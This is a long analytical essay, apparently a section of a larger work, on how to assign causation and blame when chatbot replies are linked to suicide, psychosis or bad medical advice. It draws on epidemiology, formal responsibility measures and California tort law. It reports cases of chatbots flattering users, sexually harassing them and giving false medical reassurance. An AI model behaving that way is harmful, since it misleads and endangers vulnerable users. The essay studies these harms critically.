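Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that nobody should be confident that a person who died by suicide would have lived without the chatbot, because experts who have spent decades studying suicide often fail to predict it in their own patients. It cites a review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. The article accepts that a chatbot could make things worse for someone in crisis, but finds no evidence that the person's hopelessness would have gone away without it.

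Research supports the premise that it is hard to predict who will die by suicide. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 37 studies that followed psychiatric patients for an average of just over five years. Of the patients classed as high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others, so the classification was wrong about roughly 95% of the high-risk group. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), Spittal, Guo and colleagues combined 53 studies and found that algorithms do little better, since only 6 to 17% of the people they flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

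An event can be hard to predict and still have a cause that we can identify afterwards, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Teismann and colleagues say prediction fails mainly because suicide is rare. In one study they discuss, about 1 in 3,000 people without suicidal thoughts died by suicide over four years, compared with 10 in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts almost every day. Predicting suicide for everyone in the second group would have been wrong 99.7% of the time, even though their risk was ten times as high.

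Suppose an exposure *caused* a tenfold rise in a rare harm. Predicting which exposed people would be harmed would fail just as badly, yet nine in ten of the harms among exposed people would not have happened without the exposure. Investigators also know more after the harm than a clinician did before it, since they may have months of messages that no clinician saw.

Techdirt is still right that confident claims about one death need more support than a disturbing transcript. But the same uncertainty weakens a company's claim that the user would have died anyway, since clinicians can't make that kind of prediction. The family also doesn't have to show that the person's hopelessness would have disappeared. Suicidal thoughts rise and fall, so a different reply could have made a difference by helping the person through one night.

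### From a group to one person

The nine in ten is a *probability of necessity*: the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. Researchers can estimate it from the relative risk, or RR, which is the risk of harm among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. When RR is at least 1, and under two assumptions, the formula is

probability of necessity = (RR − 1) / RR.

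Suppose that among people who don't get a certain kind of reply from a chatbot, 10 in every 10,000 suffer a certain harm. If the relative risk (RR) is 1.5, then 15 in every 10,000 who do get the reply suffer that harm. Ten of these would have been harmed anyway and the reply accounts for the other 5, so the probability of necessity is 5/15, or one third. If RR = 3, the reply accounts for 20 of 30 harms, or two thirds. If RR = 2, the probability is one half. So when the relative risk is above 2, the harm more likely than not depended on the reply, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in civil cases.

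The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that the two groups would have had the same risk if neither had been exposed. If people in distress talk to chatbots more, heavy users could come to harm three times as often as other people even if the chatbots cause none of the harm. Putting RR = 3 into the formula would then give two thirds when the true answer is zero.

The formula also assumes that the exposure protects nobody. Techdirt quotes several users who say a chatbot saved their lives, and mentions 30 users of the companion app Replika who reported the same. These reports also depend on a counterfactual, which is no easier to check. Suppose RR = 1.5, so that 15 people come to harm with the chatbot where 10 would have without it. If the chatbot protects 4 of those 10, only 6 of the 15 harms would have happened anyway, and the chatbot accounts for the other 9. The probability of necessity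 is then 60%, not 33%. Even with a relative risk of 1, a chatbot could harm five people and save five others. So where there is no confounding, the formula gives a minimum, and a company can't show that its product harmed nobody by showing that users do no worse on average.

The formula suits reruns of a chatbot especially well because investigators control the prompt, which prevents confounding. In the three-word example, leaving out the safety instruction raises the chance of a bad reply from 0.1 to 0.5. RR is therefore 5, and the formula gives 80%, the minimum we found before.

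Like the but-for test, the probability of necessity is blind to preemption, so it is zero for the man in the running example.

### What studies of users have found

Applying the formula to chatbots and serious harm requires a relative risk that reflects causation, and current research doesn't provide one. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of studies on companion and therapy chatbots, describes harms such as dependence as documented for some groups but "not yet quantified as population-level causal effects".

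Randomised trials are the best protection against confounding, because chance decides who gets which treatment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describe a randomised trial run by OpenAI and MIT. The trial compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, as well as personal, non-personal and open-ended conversations. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can show that one kind of use is worse than another but not what would have happened without a chatbot.

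*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, with 20,847 participants. Among people who used AI at least daily, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else, a relative risk of about 1.24. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users' odds of having such symptoms were 1.29 times as high. Even if daily use caused the whole unadjusted difference and protected nobody, the probability of necessity (the chance that a daily user with these symptoms would not have had them without daily use) would be only about 19%.

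There are reasons to doubt that AI use caused the whole difference. Perlis and colleagues say their results could equally be explained by depressed people turning to AI more often. On a 27-point scale of symptoms, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, so the heavier of these two groups of users did not have worse symptoms. Only personal use, not use for work or school, was clearly associated with depression. This could mean that personal conversations do harm or that unhappy people have more of them.

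Other studies suggest that why people use AI matters more than how much they use it. *Beyond Frequency* found practically no association between how often Chinese university students used AI and their depressive symptoms (standardised coefficient −0.016, where 0 means no association). Students who used it for company had slightly more symptoms (0.039), while those who used it to search for information had fewer (−0.089). In a survey of older people in Guangzhou, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that those who used chatbots for company were less lonely than others. Among these users, however, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier.

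*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times, which at least shows the order of events. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later, and social anxiety predicted loneliness. Opposing effects like these could average close to zero, hiding changes in both directions.

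Research on chatbots that therapists or researchers build for treatment is more favourable. Perlis and colleagues cite a randomised trial that suggested a benefit from a chatbot trained specifically to discuss mental health symptoms. That trial provides little evidence about the effects of a general chatbot that someone uses alone at night, as the families in the lawsuits describe.

Serious harm is rarer, so researchers have to look for it in medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use appeared to make their symptoms worse. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in previously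 healthy people in 3. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode.

These figures depend on what clinicians happened to ask and write down, so the true number could be much higher. The labels also presuppose what a causal study would have to prove, since calling a chatbot an "amplifier" means judging that the patient would have been less ill without it. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 interactions entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing with users too readily. They add that their design can't establish causation, and chatbot use was also growing over the same period.

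Reports on individual patients can suggest how a chatbot might worsen a delusion, such as by agreeing with it. *The Parallel Consultation* warns that these reports show only that symptoms appeared or worsened around the time of chatbot use. Counting the reports doesn't help much. The numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, for example, include a survey of 1,004 students and an article that proposes a theory.

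Developers have data on far more people. Bergson and colleagues quote OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI data showing signs of severe distress in more than a million ChatGPT users. The company can use these numbers to work out how many people it needs to be ready to help, but not how many its product has harmed. People in crisis look for someone to talk to, so the numbers could be just as high if every conversation helped.

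No ethical trial could give patients false advice about medicines and wait to see who fell ill. Evidence that people follow such advice and are injured comes mostly from individual cases, such as the man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide. These cases can't show how often such injuries happen.

### What remains uncertain about one user

Even a perfectly measured relative risk would describe only the average member of a group. Suppose a trial somehow showed that false reassurance about a medicine triples the risk of harm. If we knew only that a man got the reassurance and came to harm, the probability that the reassurance caused the harm would be two thirds. That probability falls almost to zero if his messages show that he had thrown the tablets away before he asked, and rises well above two thirds if he wrote that he would do whatever the chatbot told him.

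Investigators can instead combine what they know about the system with what they know about the user. In the three-word example, the chance that a safety instruction would have changed the reply is between 80% and 100%. Suppose that, after reading the man's messages, investigators estimate a 60% chance that a safer reply would have kept him on his medicine, allowing for the possibility that he would have found bad advice elsewhere. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 48% and 60% that the instruction would have prevented the harm. Because that range includes values below and above 50%, investigators can't tell whether the instruction would more likely than not have prevented it.

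More reruns wouldn't narrow that range, because the existing ones already show how often the chatbot goes wrong with and without the instruction. The estimate for the man matters more, since the whole range lies above one half if that estimate is 70% and below one half if it is 45%. Investigators may have to base the estimate on a few messages and a browser history, and careful people could easily disagree by more than 25 percentage points.

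## How much responsibility falls to the company, the user and others

A list of causes doesn't show how to divide responsibility among the people behind them. Under the modified HP definition, the man's harm in the running example has four causes: the untested release, the wrong reply, his decision to stop and the pharmacist's lapse. Anyone who thinks the company was more responsible than the pharmacist, or who has to divide the compensation between them, needs a measure of how responsible each one was.

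### How close each event was to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed the best-known measure. Suppose Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, but one of them would have been if five other voters had switched sides, making it 6 to 5. If k is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is

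1 / (k + 1).

Each voter therefore scores 1/6 after an 11 to 0 win. After a 6 to 5 win, every vote for Mr B was already decisive, so k = 0 and each of his voters scores 1. An event that is not a cause scores 0. Six voters can score 1 each, so the scores are not shares of a total, and a high score for the pharmacist does not lower the company's score.

The measure has some psychological support. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A model based on the measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right number.

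In the running example, the man would have found the false advice elsewhere without the wrong reply, so the harm did not depend on the reply as things stood. But the 2004 rule counts only changes to the facts. The man did not actually find the advice elsewhere, so holding S at 0 changes nothing, and with S = 0 the harm does depend on the reply. So k = 0 and the reply scores 1. Chockler and Halpern get the same result for Suzy, whose rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. They add that we might refuse to consider a case in which Billy throws accurately and still misses. If we likewise refuse to consider a case in which the man looks for the advice and doesn't find it, we have to change his inclination to look instead. That is one change, so the reply scores 1/2.

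*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that the 2004 rule also assumes that every cause is a single event. The modified HP definition, however, allows joint causes. In *Actual Causality* (2016), Halpern adapted the rule to count the size of the witness, meaning the facts we hold fixed to show that something was a cause. The score is 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the cause and the number of variables held fixed. The wrong reply involves one event and one variable, so it scores 1/2. The two rules therefore give it different scores, unless we rule out the failed search.

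| Event | 2004 rule | 2004 rule without the failed search | Halpern's later rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untested release | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wrong reply | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Man stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pharmacist does not check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inclination to look elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later rule falls between the but-for test, which does not count the reply as a cause, and the modified HP definition, which counts it as a cause like any other. But neither rule measures fault, so a man who believed a false statement scores as high as a pharmacist who neglected a duty.

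Both rules also give odd results for long conversations. If the chatbot reassures the man ten times and any four reassurances would have been enough, each one scores 1/7. If it had reassured him thirty times, each would score only 1/27, so each reply's score falls as the chatbot reassures him more. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by scoring the agent rather than each action. Under their methods, an agent can't lower its score by increasing the number of its own actions that would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The methods also take into account how many of the outcome's causes include an action by the agent.

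### What the company should have known, and what testing costs

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts, but people act without knowing them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of *blame*, which averages the agent's degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

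Suppose the developer thinks that 1 in 100 patients who ask about a medicine will stop taking it because of a wrong reply and come to harm. Its degree of blame for the harm to any one patient is then 0.01. If tests would have shown that the true figure was 15 in 100, its degree of blame based on what it should have known is 0.15. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be based on either actual beliefs or what should have been known. In their example, a doctor has not read about a drug's side effects, and a lawyer argues that he should have. If a developer skipped its tests, using its actual beliefs would reward it for not testing.

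The result also depends on which outcome we consider. If 1,000 patients ask the chatbot, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, at least one will almost certainly be harmed. So even by the developer's own optimistic estimate, its degree of blame for "some patient comes to harm" is close to 1.

Blame also depends on what it would have cost to act differently. Nobody blames Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use this example to motivate a formula. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome, let δ be the amount by which a makes the outcome more likely than a′ does (or 0 if it doesn't). Let c be the cost of each action. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

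δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

N is larger than the cost of any alternative, and a larger N makes costs matter less. The overall score is the highest score for any alternative.

Suppose releasing the chatbot untested harms 15% of the patients who ask. Testing would cut this to 2% at a cost of 10 units, and withholding the chatbot would cut it to zero at a cost of 80. With N = 100, the score is 0.13 × 0.9 = 0.117 relative to testing and 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 relative to withholding, so the company is blameworthy mainly for skipping the tests. With N = 1,000, the scores are 0.129 and 0.138, so it is blameworthy mainly for releasing the chatbot at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. A company and a bereaved family would presumably choose very different values.

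### Dividing blame within a group

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. Each can argue that the others would have destroyed the stock even if he had held back. If they all had good reason to expect this, each fisherman's score may fall well below an equal share, even though together they could have saved the stock.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) reports that Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first assign blameworthiness to groups, then divide it among individuals by the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. Each person's share is the average amount by which their arrival would raise the group's blameworthiness if people joined one at a time, in random order.

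In a simplified version of the running example, a group scores 1 if its members could have prevented the harm and 0 if they couldn't. If the man had no other source of advice, the company, the man and the pharmacist could each have prevented the harm alone. Whoever joins the group first raises the score from 0 to 1, and each of them is first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility. If the man did have another source, the company could not have prevented the harm alone and adds nothing to any group, so its share is zero and the man and the pharmacist get half each. The Shapley division gives shares that add up to 1, which is convenient for splitting a bill, but in this form it doesn't account for preemption, and neither does the but-for test.

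Qi and colleagues object that people who contribute more to a task may receive more of the blame. For instance, a skilled pharmacist who would have caught the error would get a larger share than an incompetent one who would have missed it.

### When the only human is the user

Qi and colleagues' own framework is for systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a human. They call an error *inevitable* if a human working alone would also have made it, and *avoidable* otherwise. For inevitable errors, they then ask whether the AI had flagged the case for human review.

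| Error | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Inevitable | Yes | The human who decided |

A test of this approach used chest X-rays that might show pneumonia. A simple neural network acted as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable ones that the AI had not flagged, and 2 were inevitable ones that it had. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for only 2 errors, because the AI had been confident about nearly all the cases that went wrong.

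Their verdict on inevitable errors that the AI did not flag seems odd, since asking the doctor would have changed nothing. They justify it by a standard under which an AI should always consider that a human might help. Preemption is a simpler justification. The AI's decision produced the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor's identical mistake was only a backup cause that never took effect, like the false advice that the man never had to look for.

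In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. Agreement with the correct grades was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Qi and colleagues subtracted this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. By their own definition, they should have compared 0.478 with the agreement between two human graders. Human graders don't agree perfectly either, so the figure of 0.522 probably overstates the AI's part.

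The framework fits chatbots poorly because the only human involved is usually the user. In the X-ray system, a flag passes the case to someone better at judging it. When a chatbot adds "check with your doctor", the decision goes back to the user, who asked because he didn't know the answer. If that counted as a flag, a company could add the sentence to every reply and make its users responsible for every inevitable error. The framework also assumes that an AI either decides or asks for help, but a chatbot can do both in one message, so there is no category for a reply that is both wrong and flagged.

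A flag should shift responsibility only if it passes the decision to someone better able to make it. For example, the chatbot could connect the man to a pharmacist, or wait until he has spoken to one before saying whether he can stop.

### What someone must believe to be responsible

The company's best excuse in the running example is that the man would have found the same advice elsewhere. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a definition that deals with this excuse directly. It has three conditions:

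- Control: the agent had control over the action.
- Causation: the action caused the outcome, according to Beckers's repaired version of the NESS test.
- Belief: the agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making the agent less likely to be its cause.

The second half of the belief condition covers cases like a firing squad in which every marksman knows that the prisoner will die even if he himself doesn't shoot. If only the probability of death mattered, none of the marksmen would be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Similarly, a company that knows its users can find bad advice anywhere could still have avoided giving it to them itself.

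However, making harm less likely takes priority over making oneself less likely to be a cause of it. Beckers describes an assassin who flips a switch that makes an explosion certain, when it would otherwise have been 60% likely. Flipping the switch lowers the probability that his own choice will be a cause of the explosion, from 60% to 40%, but he is plainly responsible. For the same reason, a company should not make its chatbot refuse every medical question just to avoid being a cause of harm, if careful answers would protect more patients.

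Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times any increase in the probability of causing it. He leaves the weight α open. If the man would have come to harm anyway, the first term is zero and the company's score comes entirely from the second. If α is small, "he would have found it elsewhere" is then an almost complete excuse.

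The man who believed the chatbot's reassurance thought that stopping was safe, so he meets the belief condition weakly or not at all, whereas a patient who knew the risk and accepted it meets it fully. The developer is harder to judge because the definition uses the agent's own beliefs, and a developer that never tested its chatbot may sincerely have expected no errors. To avoid excusing such a developer, we would have to use the beliefs a careful developer would have had, as Chockler and Halpern suggest for the doctor.

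Beckers intends his definition to cover AI systems, and counts an action as under a system's control whenever its program runs correctly. But the belief condition requires the system to assign probabilities to harm, and a language model outputs probabilities of the next piece of text, so it is unclear whether a chatbot has beliefs in the required sense. Even if it does, calling it responsible would not settle whom to blame, because Beckers treats responsibility as only a precondition for blame.

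No formula so far includes every factor that people consider relevant. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) list nine, which Qi and colleagues give as causality, role, knowledge, objective foreseeability, capability, intent, desire, autonomy and character. The man's sister differs from the pharmacist in role because she had no duty to check his medicine. The difference between knowledge and objective foreseeability matters most for the developer, which did not know about the errors but could have. The list has no mathematical formula for combining the factors, so two people could agree on all nine and still disagree about who was more responsible.

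### Whether anyone has to answer for what a chatbot says

Some philosophers think that nobody may be responsible for certain harms that AI systems cause, and they call this a responsibility gap. Following Matthias (2004), they argue that a person is responsible for an event only if he could have controlled and foreseen it, and that the maker of a system that learns can neither control nor foresee what it will do on a particular occasion. In Matthias's example, a lift that learns from traffic in an office building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Neither the lift's maker nor anyone else chose this behaviour or could have predicted it.

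Critics answer that such cases are ordinary accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to find a culprit, or that someone could have taken more care. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that these replies don't work for speech. Someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to you in particular to have good reason for saying so, and owes you an apology or an excuse if they are wrong. A chatbot can make the same statement, but it seems unable to owe anyone anything.

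The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy through which the company speaks. Löhr accepts this for some exchanges, such as ordering chocolate from Amazon through its assistant Alexa, but not for most of what a more advanced assistant would say. If such an assistant fails to turn on the oven while it is still learning your habits, he thinks Amazon doesn't owe you an apology, because the product works as described and Amazon can't control each mistake. On his view, we must then either extend responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude that they don't really make statements.

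His argument is more convincing for a cold dinner than for a patient's collapse. He agrees that the company is responsible for a defective product, and Matthias says the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. So even if nobody at the company told the patient he could stop his medicine, people there released a system that tells patients such things. The gap concerns who should apologise for what the chatbot said, and leaves open who should compensate the patient for his injury.

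The premise about foresight is also weak for chatbots. A developer can't predict a single reply, but it can learn how often the answer is dangerous by asking the same question many times. Insurers similarly can estimate how often houses burn down without knowing which ones will.

Voinea and colleagues rely on this kind of general foresight and on companies' power to change a chatbot after release. A company can't know which users will become attached to a chatbot, but it can expect that some will. And when the makers of the companion app Replika noticed its chatbots were sexually harassing users, they reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic roleplay. Voinea and colleagues add that companies make some harms more likely by design. A chatbot that tells a user it missed him yesterday draws on habits people have learned from human relationships, and its messages appear in a window that looks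 like a chat with a friend. Voinea and colleagues think a company may have to withdraw a chatbot that keeps causing grave harm in foreseeable situations despite serious efforts to fix it.

Most of this applies to the untested medical chatbot, but the argument about design applies only partly. Voinea and colleagues treat conversations with chatbots as a form of make-believe, whereas a man who asks about his tablets wants a true answer. If anything, this makes the company's duty to test its medical advice easier to defend.

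Holding companies responsible because they can monitor conversations gives them a reason either to read private messages about health or to make themselves unable to read them. A duty to test chatbots before release avoids both problems, because companies can test without real patients.

### The case for the user's responsibility

Users do a great deal to shape what a chatbot tells them. Voinea and colleagues call users co-creators, who choose the chatbot's character, correct replies they dislike and steer the conversation. One woman, Ayrin, gave ChatGPT the personality of a possessive boyfriend and said she didn't believe he was real. Someone who spends weeks pushing a chatbot towards the answer he wants, perhaps by telling it he is writing a novel, is partly responsible for that answer.

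The user also knows things the company doesn't, such as whether he has read the leaflet in the packet, what else he takes and how he felt the last time he missed a dose. He can ask a pharmacist for free, and he decides whether to act on the chatbot's answer.

The strongest argument against making a company pay whenever an adult knowingly takes a risk after an accurate answer is that the company will stop giving such answers. Other careful users, including patients who want to discuss side effects before they see a doctor, will then lose information they have every right to. Treating adults as unable to weigh advice is also disrespectful, even when the motive is to protect them.

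This is a good case against the patient who knew the risks and followed correct instructions, but a much weaker one against the man in the running example, because the chatbot misinformed him. It is weaker still against a child, or against someone whose illness makes it hard for them to question the chatbot's replies.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This approach doesn't require ranking the causes. Suppose a chatbot's wrong answers about medicines injure 100 people a year, and the company could prevent 90 of the injuries with $2 million of testing. The chatbot's five million users could prevent the same 90 by each calling a pharmacist before acting, but at $3 of time per call, that would cost $15 million. Under Calabresi's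 approach, the company should therefore bear the cost of those injuries. If the injuries came instead from allergies that users knew about but didn't mention, the users could prevent them more cheaply by adding a sentence to their question.

The more common an error is, the less it tends to stand out as the cause of any one injury, so ranking causes can draw the company's attention away from common errors. Calabresi's approach keeps it there, however the public explains each case. It also avoids the responsibility gap, because someone can owe money without being to blame.

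There are good objections to making whoever could have prevented the harm with the least expense or effort pay for it. The company usually has the best information about what testing costs and has a reason to exaggerate those costs. The effort must also be judged by the person's circumstances, since a phone call that takes most people ten minutes may be beyond someone in a crisis. And the approach can pick out people who had nothing to do with the injury. A patient's neighbours might prevent many overdoses with little effort by knocking on the door each evening, but nobody thinks they should pay for failing to do so. Causation is therefore still needed to decide who can be considered for payment, even if it doesn't settle which of them should pay.

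Making the company pay could also make users careless. This effect is probably minor for physical injuries, because compensation doesn't restore anyone's health, so most people still have a reason to avoid getting hurt.

### Autonomous systems and several suppliers

People rate responsibility differently when a story describes an AI as choosing its own means or splits the AI into separately named parts. Responsibility itself should shift only if the new description reflects a difference in what someone knew, could have done or would have had to give up to do it.

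An AI system's autonomy sometimes affects how much responsibility each party bears. A user who asks a system for money and leaves the method to it has less control over the method than one who tells it to hack a bank, so he is less responsible for the method. The company should bear the responsibility he loses, because it decided to sell a system that chooses its own methods, knowing that it could not approve each one. That decision also gives the company a reason to test the system more. But calling the same chatbot "autonomous" only after an injury does not change what the company did.

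Splitting a system among several firms can distort the formal measures as well as people's ratings. In the version where the man had no other source of advice, the Shapley division gave the company, the man and the pharmacist a third each. If three firms had supplied the chatbot, one providing the language model, one the app and one the safety filter, the shares would depend on whether care by just one of those firms would have been enough to prevent the harm.

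| Who supplies the chatbot | Suppliers' total share | Man | Pharmacist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three firms, any one of which could have prevented the error | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Three firms, which could have prevented it only together | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The man's share varies from 20% to 45% across the three cases, even though he receives the same reply and does the same thing in each. In the last case, the first two suppliers to join add nothing, and the third adds something only if neither the man nor the pharmacist has joined yet, which happens in one order out of ten. A company could therefore cut its side's share by dividing the work among firms so that none could have fixed the problem alone.

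The remedy is to treat the suppliers as one party when comparing them with the user, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest for the fishermen, and then to divide the joint share among the suppliers. A patient can't be expected to know which firm wrote the filter, and a product's makers shouldn't become less responsible because there are more of them. This extends to firms Triantafyllou and colleagues' principle that an agent shouldn't become less responsible because more of its actions would have had to change.

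Differences between the suppliers matter in dividing that joint share. A firm that sold its model with a clear warning against medical use has a better defence than the firm that ignored the warning. Even a supplier whose lapse made no difference may deserve some blame. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified HP definition, only the first company is a cause. But the second didn't know how much the first would dump, so it still gets some blame. Similarly, a firm that supplies a useless filter risks patients' safety, even if the model's answer was so misleading that a good filter would have missed it too.

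## How courts handle causation in chatbot cases

A degree of responsibility can be any number from 0 to 1, but jurors have to answer yes or no when a judge asks whether a company caused an injury. They divide the fault among the company, the user and anyone else only if they answer yes.

American courts first ask about factual cause, which is whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm at all. They usually decide this with the but-for test. They then ask about legal cause, also called proximate cause, which is whether there is some reason not to hold the defendant liable even though it contributed. Judges openly treat this second step as a matter of policy. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, quote the state's Supreme Court as explaining that an event's causes "may be traced back to the dawn of humanity",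 so the law has to limit liability.

California's rules matter most here, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and many of the suits against it are in the state's courts.

### The substantial factor test

In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a Supreme Court of California case, a friend's family took a 12-year-old boy who could not swim to a lake. The friend, aged 14, pushed him out into deep water on a paddleboard and admitted rocking it before it tipped over. The boy drowned. The jury found that the family had been negligent, but that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death.

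The judges thought the instruction's term "proximate cause" had probably misled the jury. In one study, 23% of participants misunderstood the term, taking it to mean something like "approximate cause" or "estimated cause". Jurors who knew the word "proximate" might still look for whatever was closest to the death in time or space. The court therefore rejected the old instruction and adopted one that asks whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in causing the harm. The change helps people who sue over chatbots, because the act closest to the harm is usually the user's own.

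Conduct is a substantial factor if reasonable people would think it helped bring about the harm. A remote or trivial connection is not enough, but even a very minor force counts if it did cause harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2003), a defendant cannot escape liability just because another person or event was also a substantial factor. In the running example, the company could not defend itself merely by arguing that the pharmacist also contributed to the harm.

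The man's difficulty comes from an optional last sentence in the main instruction, which says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. He would have found the same false advice elsewhere, so the chatbot's wrong reply does not count as a substantial factor.

Judges leave the sentence out when several causes operate independently at the same time and each would have been enough alone. Two chatbots that both reassured him on the same evening would fit this exception, so neither company could defend itself by arguing that the other's chatbot would have been enough. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds*, a cigarette case, the court extended the exception to more than two causes where only some combinations are enough, which would cover three chatbots if any two could have persuaded him. Read literally, the exception covers these cases of overdetermination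 but not preemption, because the advice he never looked up was not operating at all.

His lawyer could reply that the harm would not have been *the same*. The man might have taken another week to find the advice, and a more careful pharmacist might have been on duty by then. The judges in *Mitchell* quoted a textbook that recommends the substantial factor test when a similar but not identical result would have followed without the defendant's act. It is unclear how similar two harms must be to count as the same, but a patient who would have had an identical collapse a day later has a weak argument that the harm was different.

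The injured person also has the burden of proving that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must decide for the defendant. So when investigators can only put the chance that a safer reply would have prevented the harm at between 48% and 60%, the company has a real prospect of winning.

Courts don't expect mathematical certainty, though. Jurors may rely on ordinary experience. If people would expect an act to produce a certain result, and the result followed, jurors may infer that the act caused it. They need an expert only for matters beyond common experience, such as whether reducing an epilepsy drug can kill someone. They may not need one to decide whether a boy would have confided in his mother if a chatbot had not discouraged him.

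### When suicide or crime relieves the defendant

A superseding cause relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability even though the earlier wrong contributed to the harm. American courts once treated suicide as a superseding cause almost automatically. In 1882 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim over a passenger who was injured in a train wreck, became insane and killed himself. In *Little v. Chicago Hoist & Body Co* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court still described this as the rule in most jurisdictions.

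In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal rejected any blanket rule. A widow and her children claimed that the defendants had deliberately harassed and humiliated her husband until he took his own life. The judges suspected that the older cases rested on the view of suicide as a felony, for which the English Crown had once seized the dead person's goods. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so they felt free to consider the question afresh.

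The court distinguished intentional wrongs from negligent ones. Someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the suicide was unforeseeable or the person "knew what he was doing". This departs sharply from Hart and Honoré's principle that an informed choice breaks the causal chain, but the court stayed close to that principle for negligence. If the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, his decision supersedes the defendant's negligence as the cause. If the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, the defendant can be liable.

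The negligence rule fits poorly with modern ideas about mental illness because it divides people into those who can control themselves and those who can't. Later judges have read "insanity" broadly in this setting. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), the California Court of Appeal cited definitions that include any disorder leaving a person unable to reason or exercise his will. Those definitions might still exclude someone who plans his death over several weeks.

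Crimes by other people follow a different rule. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant escapes liability by proving that another person committed a crime or an intentional wrong after the defendant's conduct, and that the defendant neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone was likely to take advantage of the situation in that way. The act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because such an act was likely. The California Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), where a doctor allegedly failed to recognise that a baby had been beaten, and her abusers injured her again after she went home.

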